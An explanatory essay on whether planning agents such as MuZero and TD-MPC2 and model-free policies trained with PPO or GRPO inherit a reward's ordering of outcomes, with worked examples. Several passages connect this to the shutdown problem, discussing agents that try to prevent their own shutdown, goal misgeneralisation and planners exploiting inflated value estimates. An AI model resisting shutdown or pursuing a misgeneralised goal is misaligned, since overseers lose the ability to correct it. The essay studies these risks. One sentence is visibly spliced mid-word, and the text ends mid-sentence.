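# Learned reward and value models in planning agents and model-free policies: which agents inherit the reward's ordering

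## Rewards, values, policies, and what it means to inherit an ordering

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, usually a computer program, by giving it a number, called the reward, after each action and adjusting the agent so that it collects more reward. Agents differ in what they retain of the reward after training. Some contain a learned function that scores possible courses of action, and they choose between several plans by comparing their scores. Others have no such function. Training changed how likely they are to take each action in a given situation, based on the reward, and they act on those likelihoods.

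A reward assigns each outcome a number, which puts the outcomes in order, with ties allowed. An agent trained on the reward may order outcomes differently, or have no ordering. There are two competing explanations for when an agent inherits the reward's order, one based on the agent's design and the other on its level of capability.

### Reward, return and value

*Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the basic loop. At each step the agent receives some indication of the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its *policy*, a function from what it observes to probabilities over its actions. The agent isn't told which action would have been best, so it learns about an option by trying it or by generalising from similar options.

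The simplest such problem has only one state. Kaelbling and colleagues picture it as a room full of gambling machines, where the agent must decide which arm to pull. Suppose there are three options with fixed payoffs: A pays 10, B pays 8 and C pays 3. Before training, the policy picks A with probability 0.10, B with probability 0.05 and C with probability 0.85. Such a lopsided start is realistic. A language model, for instance, begins reward training with strong tendencies learned from text, and its most frequent answer may not earn the highest reward. If training also penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point, the starting policy serves as the *reference policy*.

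Most problems run over many steps. The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a newer overview with the same title, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

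The same rewards can rank actions differently depending on how we combine them. Kaelbling and colleagues construct a small environment with three opening actions. Summing rewards over five steps gives the actions 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. Summing over an unlimited future with a discount factor of 0.9 gives 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average reward per step. "The reward's ordering" of trajectories therefore means their ordering by one particular return, with the horizon and discount factor fixed.

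A *value function* gives the expected return from a state when an agent follows a given policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes reward as an "immediate measure of performance" and value as performance in the long run. An *action-value function* gives the expected return for taking a particular action in a state and following the policy from then on. Subtracting the state's value from the action's value gives the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. In the example with A, B and C, the starting policy earns 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.95 on average, which is the value of the single state. The advantages are +6.05 for A, +4.05 for B and −0.95 for C.

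Values depend on the policy as well as on the reward. Suppose going right gives a certain reward of 4, while going left leads to a fork where one branch gives 10 and the other gives 0. Under a policy that takes the good branch one time in five, going left is worth 2, so going right is better. Under a policy that always takes the good branch, going left is worth 10. The reward is the same in both cases, but the two action-value functions rank the first moves in opposite orders.

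### Scorers, models and planning

A *scorer* is any learned function that gives a number to a state, an action, a plan or an answer. Scorers include learned value and action-value functions, as well as *reward models*. A reward model learns to predict the reward, often from human judgements about which of two answers is better.

A *model of the environment* predicts what an action would lead to. According to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018), an agent with a model can return to the same state as often as it likes and work out what each action would bring, whereas an agent without one has to continue from wherever its last action left it, as people do in the physical world. *Planning* means using the model to work out consequences before acting. A *planning agent* generates possible futures when it makes a decision, scores them and acts on the scores.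 A *model-free policy* is trained on rewards without a model of the environment, and after training it acts without consulting a scorer.

Some agents fit neither description, and the textbook labels "model-based" and "model-free" don't match the distinction. Moerland and colleagues describe the ways planning and learning can connect, including algorithms that use the results of planning as training targets for a policy and then act from the policy alone. Such an agent is usually called model-based, although it does no search when it acts. Conversely, some model-free methods keep a scorer as their only decision rule. Value-based methods, as *Towards a Domain-Specific Modelling Environment for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, store a value function and no explicit policy; typically the agent compares the values of the available actions and takes the one with the highest value.

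Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a *critic*, a value function whose estimates guide the policy's updates. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. The policy can act without the critic, which developers often remove after training.

### Why a number for every option leaves no gaps

An ordering is *complete* if, for any two options, one is better or the two are exactly equal. It is *transitive* if X is at least as good as Z whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, observe that researchers often assume both properties when they study the preferences of people and artificial agents.

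Any function u that gives each option a real number produces a complete and transitive ordering if we rank X above Y when u(X) > u(Y). The ordering is complete because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. It is transitive because if u(X) ≥ u(Y) and u(Y) ≥ u(Z), then u(X) ≥ u(Z). This holds whatever the options are and however accurate the function is, so even a scorer with random weights has a complete and transitive ordering.

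This includes options that look hard to compare. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) defines what it is for a reward function r and a value function V to express preferences between two stretches of behaviour. Add up the rewards along each stretch, add the value of the state where it stops, and compare:

h is at least as good as h′ if and only if Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) ≥ Σ r(s′ₜ, a′ₜ) + V(s′_T′)

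The stretches can always be compared, even if they differ in length, because each total is one number on a common scale. When outcomes are uncertain, expected return ranks *lotteries* (probability distributions over trajectories) in the same way.

A real-valued function orders only what it can take as input, so a scorer for chess positions can't rank chess against holidays. Every such function gives a complete and transitive ordering of its inputs, but some complete and transitive orderings can't be represented by any real-valued function. An example is an ordering that ranks options by safety first, and by usefulness only when safety is exactly tied, where both vary continuously. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses priority orderings of this general kind in a proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown.

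Incomplete orderings contain *preferential gaps*, in which an agent prefers neither of two options and a small improvement to one of them does not change this. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* contrasts such gaps with indifference. Someone choosing between two envelopes with three dollars in each is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either envelope would make them prefer it. The same person may lack a preference between working as an accountant at one salary and as a clown at another, and may still lack one after the accountant's salary goes up by a dollar. A single real-valued function cannot produce this gap. If u(accountant) equals u(clown), any raise that increases u(accountant) lifts it above u(clown).

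A function with two outputs can leave two answers unordered even after one of them improves. For example, a scorer might rate answers separately for helpfulness and honesty, and rank one answer above another only if it does at least as well on both ratings and better on at least one. Answers rated (5, 2) and (3, 4) are then unordered. Raising the first answer to (6, 2) improves it, but the two are still unordered.

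### Three orderings that are easy to confuse

The training reward orders options by their return. A learned scorer, if the agent has one, orders them by its estimates, which can be wrong. A scorer that gave A 8.5 and B 9 would have a complete and transitive ordering that differed from the reward's. The agent's choices may also show an ordering. The starting policy in the example picks C most often, then A, then B, regardless of their returns.

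Thornley lists several things people can mean by "preference". One is a disposition to choose X over Y, which gives the ordering in the agent's choices. Another is a disposition to represent X as more rewarding than Y, which gives the scorer's ordering. He uses the first. A journal article with a similar title, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), also distinguishes the training reward from both. The usual formal setting for reinforcement learning includes a reward function for training the agent, but his theorems describe an agent that has finished training. They therefore apply to whatever preferences the agent has, whether or not those match the reward. The two may well differ, because even if developers always reward the behaviour they want, the agent may learn some other goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

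Inferring an ordering from choices also requires a convention, and more than one is in use. The simplest ranks X above Y if the policy gives X the higher probability. Under this convention, every policy has a complete ordering of the actions available in a given state, because probabilities are real numbers. We still have to find out whether that ordering resembles the reward's.

Under Thornley's stricter test, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. A policy that picks A 60 times in 100 and B the other 40 ranks A above B by probability, but has no preference between them by Thornley's test. Finding out whether this is indifference or a gap takes a further trial, using a slightly improved B that the policy reliably picks over the original. If the policy does not reliably pick the improved B over A as well, it has a gap.

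John Wentworth, in *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, uses yet another convention, on which an agent has no preference between two options if it will not give up either to gain the other. He adds that a one-dimensional reward signal "presumably cannot" give an agent an incentive for gaps of this sort. The hedge seems right to me

ntion, since Thornley proposes to train gaps with ordinary numerical reward. His scheme pays the agent less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so that varying its choice earns more than settling on one.

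### Four senses of inheriting an ordering

To say that an agent *inherits* the reward's ordering can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Sense | What it requires of the trained agent | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Same top choice | It picks the option with the highest reward most often | Offer A, B and C together many times: A leads the count |
| Same full ranking | It puts every pair of options in the reward's order | Read off the probabilities: A is ahead of B, and B ahead of C |
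| Use at decision time | It consults a scorer's ranking while choosing | Change the scorer's numbers and nothing else: the choices change without retraining |
| Extension to new options | It ranks options that were absent from training as the reward would | Add an option D with reward 9: D lands between A and B |

A policy that picked A 90% of the time, C 7% and B 3% would share the reward's top choice but rank B and C in the wrong order. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of option pairs in which the policy gives the higher probability to the option marked better. This policy gets two of the three pairs right, while the starting policy gets only the A and B pair right.

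An agent's ordinary choices cannot show whether it uses a scorer at decision time, because a planning agent and a model-free policy might both pick A every time. Editing the scores reveals the difference. If someone raises C's score to 12, an agent that acts on the highest score switches to C at once. A model-free policy has no score to edit, and changing the reward function would not affect its behaviour until training resumed. An agent that follows its scorer can still fail on the other three counts if the scorer is wrong.

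New options are a difficult test for planners too. A scorer that accepts D as input will give it a number, and therefore a place in the scorer's ordering, but whether that place is between A and B depends on how well the scorer generalises beyond its training data.

### Design or capability

On one view, whether an agent inherits an ordering depends on what it consults when it acts. A planning agent inherits its scorer's complete ordering because it chooses by comparing the scorer's numbers. A model-free policy has only probabilities that reward raised or lowered in the situations encountered in training, and these need not form a consistent ranking across situations.

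On the other view, any sufficiently capable agent ends up with an ordering, whatever its design. Wentworth and David Lorell defend a version of this in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. Their example is two people choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, and replacing the mushroom with pepperoni doesn't create one, so this is a preferential gap. Thornley replies to arguments of this kind that agents with gaps can choose in ways that never leave them worse off by their own standards, so the pressure to close the gaps may be weaker than it looks. Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right that agents tend to end up with a complete ordering, it would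 take a further argument to show that the ordering is the reward's.

The dispute matters for whether people will be able to switch off advanced agents. Thornley proves three theorems about when agents will try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button. Two of them assume complete preferences, so those two don't apply to an agent with the right preferential gaps. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such results need substantial further assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe, but researchers can check the completeness assumption against how agents learn and choose.

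## How a planning agent chooses with a learned value or reward model

The argument that an agent's design determines what it inherits is most persuasive for planning agents, because they choose by comparing scores. A planner usually scores only a limited set of plans, generated partly from a learned policy, and then uses the scores to choose one action. How it generates the plans and how it chooses the action both affect how closely its behaviour follows the scorer's ordering.

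### One decision by MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind trained on chess, Go, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 57 Atari video games. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, MuZero was not given the rules, but it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games.

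MuZero contains three learned functions. The *representation function* converts recent observations, such as the last few board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each action. These probabilities form the *prior*, a policy that guides the search.

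MuZero starts each decision by using its representation function to encode the current position as a hidden state. This state need not describe the board in a human-readable way, because training adjusts it only to help predict rewards, values and policies. It becomes the root of a search tree, which MuZero grows by running 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. In every state it takes the action with the highest total of

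Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking action a in state s. P(s, a) is the action's prior probability, N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have taken it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 visits. The first term favours actions that have scored well, and the second favours actions with a high prior and few visits. The second term shrinks as simulations take an action more often. MuZero rescales its Q values to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far, to keep the two terms comparable.

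The simulation continues until it takes an action that no earlier simulation has tried from that state. The dynamics function then predicts the reward and the new hidden state, and the prediction function supplies the new state's value and prior. This *expansion* step adds one state to the tree, so 800 simulations examine roughly 800 future states.

Next comes the *backup*, in which MuZero works back along the path and updates the averages. If the path from the root is l steps long and ends in a state with value v, the return for the first action is

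G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹r_l + γˡv

Suppose the path has two steps with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, the value at the end is 5, and γ is 0.997, MuZero's discount factor for Atari. Then G = 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.994 × 5 ≈ 5.97. If the first action already had three visits with an average return of 5.0, its new average is (3 × 5.0 + 5.97) / 4 ≈ 5.24.

After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action according to the visit counts at the root, not the Q values. Q values affect the choice indirectly, because the search tends to visit actions with higher Q values more often. In Atari training, MuZero picks each action with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T. The *temperature* T starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 and then 0.25 as training goes on, which makes MuZero more likely to pick the most visited action.

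Training also uses the search results. The prior learns to match the visit shares, so the next search starts from a policy that earlier searches have improved. In chess, Go and shogi, the value function learns to predict the game's result. In Atari, it learns from several steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of the value after those steps.

AlphaZero's search is almost the same, but it has a simulator that implements the rules. The simulator gives the legal moves in every position and the exact position after each move. When a line of play ends the game, for example in checkmate, AlphaZero scores it with the true result from the simulator. MuZero checks move legality only at the root. Its search can continue past the end of a game, and it scores finished games with its value function, which should keep predicting the final result.

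### Ranking sequences of movements

A robot's motors can turn by any amount within a range, so a planner cannot try every action. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) instead sample a small set of actions and run MuZero's search over the sample. Another approach is to score whole sequences of movements without a search tree.

TD-MPC2 takes this second approach. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first action and then planning again. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, including walking, running and handling objects, using the same settings for all of them. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

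Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 encodes its observations into a hidden state and has learned functions that predict rewards and later hidden states. It scores a sequence of actions by adding up the predicted rewards and a learned estimate of everything that comes afterwards, the *terminal value*:

score = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(z_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H)

Each z is a hidden state, and H is the *horizon*, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. TD-MPC2 uses a horizon of three. With that horizon and a discount factor of 0.99, an action sequence that earns 1 at each step and ends in a state worth 10 scores about 12.7. A sequence that earns 3 at each step and ends in a state worth 2 scores about 10.9, so the planner ranks it lower even though its immediate rewards are three times as large.

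To find a sequence with a high score, the planner keeps an average action and a spread for each of the three steps. It starts from its previous solution, shifted forward by one step. It then scores 512 sequences, 24 of them from a learned policy and the rest drawn at random around the current average. It computes the new average and spread from the 64 best sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores. After six rounds, or eight for robots with many joints, the agent draws an action for the first step, carries it out and starts planning again.

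The terminal value comes from an ensemble of five action-value functions. Their training target uses the lower of two estimates picked at random from the ensemble. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) explains that this counters a tendency to overestimate values.

Later systems have changed the scoring rule. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) builds on BMPC, a 2025 successor to TD-MPC2 whose policy learns entirely by imitating the planner. Its planner looks six steps ahead and computes six scores for each action sequence. The first score adds the predicted reward for one action to the learned value of the state it leads to, the second does the same after two actions, and so on. The planner ranks sequences by the average of the six scores. Suppose there were only three scores, and one sequence got 2, 3 and 10 while another got 7, 7 and 7. The first would win if only the last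 score counted, but the second would win on the average, by 7 to 5. The learned functions are the same in both cases, so the ordering of plans also depends on the scoring rule.

The system also averages over four dynamics functions and two value functions, so that an error in one has less effect. On two suites of simulated robot tasks, it reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer steps of experience. All the changes are meant to reduce error in the estimated return, and the improvement suggests that this error was limiting the earlier planner's performance.

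Evers and colleagues run the planner a second time on stored experience to produce examples for the policy to imitate. On tasks that can end early, this second run subtracts ten times the estimated uncertainty from each score. A sequence with a score of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5 drops to 5, while one with a score of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.1 drops to 7. The planner subtracts nothing when choosing how to act, so the agent has one complete ordering of plans for acting and another for teaching its policy, and the two can rank the same plans differently.

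### The plans that the search compares

A value function can rate any state in the right format, and a planner can use it to score any sequence of actions. The resulting ordering covers far more plans than the search compares. For example, one of TD-MPC2's test robots is a simulated dog whose actions each consist of 38 numbers, so a three-step plan is a list of 114 numbers. The planner scores at most 4,096 plans, in eight rounds of 512. Most of these are close to the current average, so the planner may never generate a very different plan that would score higher.

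In tree search, the prior and the number of simulations determine which plans the agent compares. In the example with options A, B and C, dividing the payoffs by 10 gives Q values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The prior is the starting policy, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. In MuZero, an action that no simulation has tried starts with a Q of 0. With c fixed at 1.25, the selection rule gives an untried B a total of 1.25 × 0.05 × √N = 0.0625√N. B gets its first visit only when this exceeds A's total of just over 1, which takes about 260 simulations. An agent that ran 50 simulations, as MuZero does in Atari, would never try B, even if B were worth far more than A, because the search can estimate an action's value only by trying it.

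When training on board games, MuZero adds random noise to the search so that it sometimes tries moves the prior would rule out. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still learned to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman well with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight actions. In Go, the trained program benefited from searches up to 100 times as long as those in training, but in Atari, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the prior alone already played well.

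Relying on the prior also has an advantage. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the prior steers the search towards actions for which MuZero's model is more accurate.

Other versions of tree search use the prior differently. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes Gumbel AlphaZero, which samples a set of candidates from the prior without repeats. It then runs simulations in rounds, eliminating the weaker candidates, and plays the last one left. Suppose it draws two of the three options in the example and eliminates the one with the lower score. About 67% of the time it draws A and plays it. The other 33% of the time it draws B and C, and plays B. It never plays C, although C has by far the highest prior, because the other candidate always scores better. In this example, the higher the scorer ranks an option, the more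 often the agent plays it. Language models can choose between sampled answers in a similar way, through best-of-K selection.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explicitly restricts the agent to actions its search has visited by setting the probability of all others to zero. Some games end after a single bad move, and an unvisited action could be such a move. The restriction also rules out unvisited actions that the agent's value function would have rated highly.

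### Search as a compromise with the prior

When the search does try an option, the option's share of the visits still depends on the prior. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out how. They showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ × KL(prior, y)

The sum is the average Q value under the policy y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here equal to Σ prior(a) × log(prior(a) / y(a)). It is zero if y equals the prior. The best policy therefore balances a high average Q value against closeness to the prior, and λ sets how much weight closeness gets.

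For |A| actions and N simulations, λ = c√N / (|A| + N), which is close to c/√N when N is large. The penalty therefore weakens as the search gets longer. The policy that strikes the best compromise is

share(a) = λ × prior(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

The proof rewrites the selection rule in terms of visit shares, counting one extra visit for each action to avoid dividing by zero. In this form, the rule always picks an action whose share of the visits is no larger than its share under the best policy. If the Q values stay fixed, this keeps each action's visit share within (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N) of its share under the best policy. With three actions, that is 0.17 after 9 simulations and 0.02 after 100.

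We can now solve the example, using c = 1.25 and the simpler form λ = c/√N. For N = 9, λ is about 0.417 and α comes to about 1.087. A's share is then 0.417 × 0.10 / 0.087, or roughly 0.48. The other shares follow in the same way:

| Simulations | A (Q = 1.0) | B (Q = 0.8) | C (Q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
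| 1,600 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Using the exact form of λ changes the row for 9 simulations to 0.59, 0.06 and 0.35, and changes the other rows little. We can check this by applying the selection rule one simulation at a time, with the Q values known from the start. Of the first nine visits, six go to A and three to C. B gets its first visit in the 17th simulation, much earlier than in the MuZero calculation above, where B's value was unknown until the search visited it.

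The search quickly corrects the top choice. The prior puts C far ahead, but A takes the lead within nine simulations and has almost all the visits by 1,600. The search never corrects the order of the other two options, because C always receives more visits than B even though it is the worst of the three.

Further search would not change this. As N grows, α approaches the highest Q value, 1.0, and an option's share becomes proportional to its prior divided by the gap between its Q value and the highest one. This is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 for B and 0.85 / 0.7 ≈ 1.21 for C, so C still gets almost five times as many visits as B. B would get more visits than C only if B's prior were more than two sevenths of C's.

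If we rank options by how often the agent picks them, which is the simplest convention, this planner's order is A, C, B. It agrees with the reward on the top choice and on two of the three pairs, but it reverses B and C. The Q values inside its search tree rank all three correctly, though. Lowering the temperature makes mistakes rarer but still leaves C ahead of B. After 100 simulations, for example, a temperature of 0.25 raises A's probability above 99%.

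The outcome depends on the form of the penalty. Grill and colleagues compare their penalty with one that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(y, prior), which makes the shares proportional to prior(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). With λ at 0.125, its value after 100 simulations, A would get 0.88, B 0.09 and C 0.03, which matches the scorer's full ranking. Two agents with identical priors and scores can therefore differ in how much of the ranking appears in their choices. Several methods for training model-free policies also use a divergence penalty.

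Grill and colleagues also tested a version of MuZero that used the exact solution in place of visit counts, both during and after the search. In Ms. Pacman with five simulations per move, it learned faster than the original and reached a higher score. With 50 simulations, the two versions performed similarly. This fits the theory, since a handful of visits can only roughly approximate the best policy.

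*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) also describes the Gumbel version of the search as repeatedly improving the prior under a penalty, using the values found so far. On this account, planning resembles training a policy on rewards. Both start with a policy and shift probability towards options with higher scores, but planning does so for one decision at a time.

### Scoring with the reward or with a learned value

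So far the Q values in the example have matched the rewards. A planner can ensure this if it knows the reward function and can follow every plan to its end. In noughts and crosses, for instance, a program can play out every possible game and score each one by the rules. If someone changed the rules so that three in a row lost, the program would play differently from its next move.

Most tasks are too long to plan through to the end, so the planner must stop early and estimate the rest. Older tree searches played random moves from that point, often to the end of the game, and used the result. AlphaZero instead uses its learned value function, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. MuZero and TD-MPC2 add predicted rewards to a learned value and do not use the true reward while planning. If developers changed the reward function after training, these agents would keep choosing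 as before until further training changed their learned functions.

In TD-MPC2, the learned value can account for nearly the whole score. If a robot earns the same reward at every step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99, the first three steps contribute 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of its return. The learned terminal value supplies the other 97%. EfficientTDMPC averages over horizons from one to six steps, so the learned value still supplies about 97% at the same discount factor.

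A planner with a learned value function pursues whatever that function rates highly. Researchers disagree about whether trained agents optimise reward, but here the reward affects the choice only through what the agent learned from it. If the value function overrates some states, the planner will look for ways to reach them. Evers and colleagues note that planners can exploit such errors by finding action sequences whose estimated return exceeds their actual return. A more thorough search can make this worse because it is better at finding the plans with the most inflated scores.

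Even an accurate value function can rank plans differently from a planner that looks further ahead. In the earlier example with the fork, going left was worth 2 under a policy that usually took the bad branch, and going right was worth 4. A planner that looks one step ahead and then uses this value goes right. With the same reward and value function, a planner that looks two steps ahead compares the branches itself, finds the plan worth 10 and goes left.

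## How a model-free policy is trained, and what remains of the reward in it

Unlike a planner, a model-free policy doesn't compare the branches of the fork when it chooses, so anything it inherits from the reward must already be in its probabilities when training ends.

### One policy-gradient update

*Policy-gradient* methods change those probabilities by trial and error. The training algorithm samples actions from the policy and estimates the advantage of each. It then adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that define its neural network) to make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The adjustment follows the average, over the sampled actions, of

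∇ log π(a | s) × Â

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Â is the estimated advantage, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in weight space that raises the action's log-probability fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, replaces Â with the return that followed the action, often minus a baseline such as the average return.

The simplest policy for the example with options A, B and C stores one number per option, called a logit, and makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. After sampling an option, the algorithm adds η × Â × (1 − π) to that option's logit and subtracts η × Â × π from each of the others, where η is the step size and π is the probability of the option whose logit is being updated.

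With η = 0.1, the starting policy will probably sample C, whose advantage is −0.95, and the update lowers C's probability from 0.850 to 0.847. If it samples A instead, whose advantage is +6.05, A's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.24 and C's falls to 0.70. B's probability also rises, from 0.05 to 0.07, even though the policy did not sample B, because B gains a little of what C loses.

On average, the update changes each logit in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage, which is 0.61 for A, 0.20 for B and −0.81 for C. B's advantage is two thirds of A's, but its logit rises only a third as fast because the policy samples B half as often as A.

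*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, writes the updates of several training methods in a common form. Each method multiplies the gradient of the log-probabilities of its training outputs by a coefficient. The reward affects only this coefficient, so an output missing from the training data contributes nothing to the update, however high its reward would have been.

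### PPO's critic and GRPO's group average

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which became a standard method for training both game-playing agents and language models. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes several passes over it. Repeated passes can push the policy too far, so PPO limits how much it gains from changing an action's probability. For each sampled action, it maximises

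min(ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

The ratio is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the stated range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, if A's probability starts at 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain, and if C's starts at 0.85, lowering it below 0.68 brings none either. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. Clipping applies to one batch at a time, so over many batches the policy can move a long way from where it started.

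PPO uses its critic to compute the advantage. After a stretch of n steps, one estimate is

Â = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_n₋₁ + γⁿV(s_n) − V(s₀)

The critic V estimates how much reward will follow the stretch and supplies the baseline. Suppose the stretch has two steps with rewards 0 and 1, V is 4 at the first state and 5 at the last, and the discount γ is 0.99. The advantage is then 0.99 + 4.90 − 4 = 1.89, and PPO makes the first action more likely. If V had been 2 at the last state, the advantage would have been −1.05, and PPO would have made the same action less likely. The critic's errors can therefore change which actions the policy learns to take.

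The two networks can also share layers, in which case training the critic to predict returns changes some of the weights the policy uses. Developers can remove the critic's output after training, but the shared layers will still reflect what the critic learned. Schulman and colleagues kept the networks separate in their comparison on robot tasks.

For a language model, the critic is typically another model of similar size. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished answer while the critic has to give a value after every token (a word or part of a word). *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that case, and computes each answer's advantage as

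Â = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this means that only two copies of the language model stay in memory during training, the current policy and the reference policy, whereas PPO also needs a value function.

Using the group average loses some information about the reward. Suppose a group of four contains C three times and A once. The rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 10, and A's advantage is 1.73. If the fourth answer is B instead, the rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 8, and B's advantage is also 1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between A and B, so that difference can affect training only through groups that contain both. The starting policy produces a group of four Cs about half the time, and the policy learns nothing about the reward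 from such a group because every advantage is zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that when GRPO samples answers in groups of two, the answer with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap between their rewards.

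Whichever method developers use, they can deploy the policy alone, without the reward model or the critic.

### The best policy under a penalty

Suppose training could sample every option as often as necessary and adjust the probabilities freely. For language models, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

Σ π(y)r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y))

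The second sum is KL(π, ref), and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, we differentiate with respect to each π(y), with a multiplier μ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. At the optimum, every option satisfies

r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / ref(y)) + 1) + μ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

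π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. The objective for any policy equals β log Z minus β times that policy's divergence from this one, and the divergence is zero only if the two policies are the same.

For the running example, set β = 5:

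| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Reference probability | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Reference × exp(reward/5) | 0.739 | 0.248 | 1.549 |
| Trained probability | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 5 × log(trained / reference) | 5.35 | 3.35 | −1.65 |

The trained policy still picks C, the worst option, more than half the time, even though training worked. Its average reward is 5.53 and its penalty is 0.88, so it scores 4.65 on the objective, compared with 3.95 for the starting policy. A policy that always picked A would get a reward of 10 but a penalty of 11.5, so it would score −1.5.

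The last row of the table shows that the reward is nevertheless recoverable. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy gives

β × log(π(y) / ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

The last term is the same for every option, so the differences between log-ratios equal the differences between rewards. A's log-ratio is exactly 2 higher than B's, and B's is exactly 5 higher than C's. The policy therefore contains the reward's complete ordering, with the right distances, even though its top choice is C.

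Sorting the options by probability alone ranks them by a different quantity, r(y) + β log ref(y), which favors options that are likely under the reference policy. This quantity is −1.5 for A, −7.0 for B and 2.2 for C, so C comes first.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the same result in terms of human judgements. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference in reward. A difference of 7, as between A and C, means that about 999 raters in 1,000 prefer A. At the optimum,

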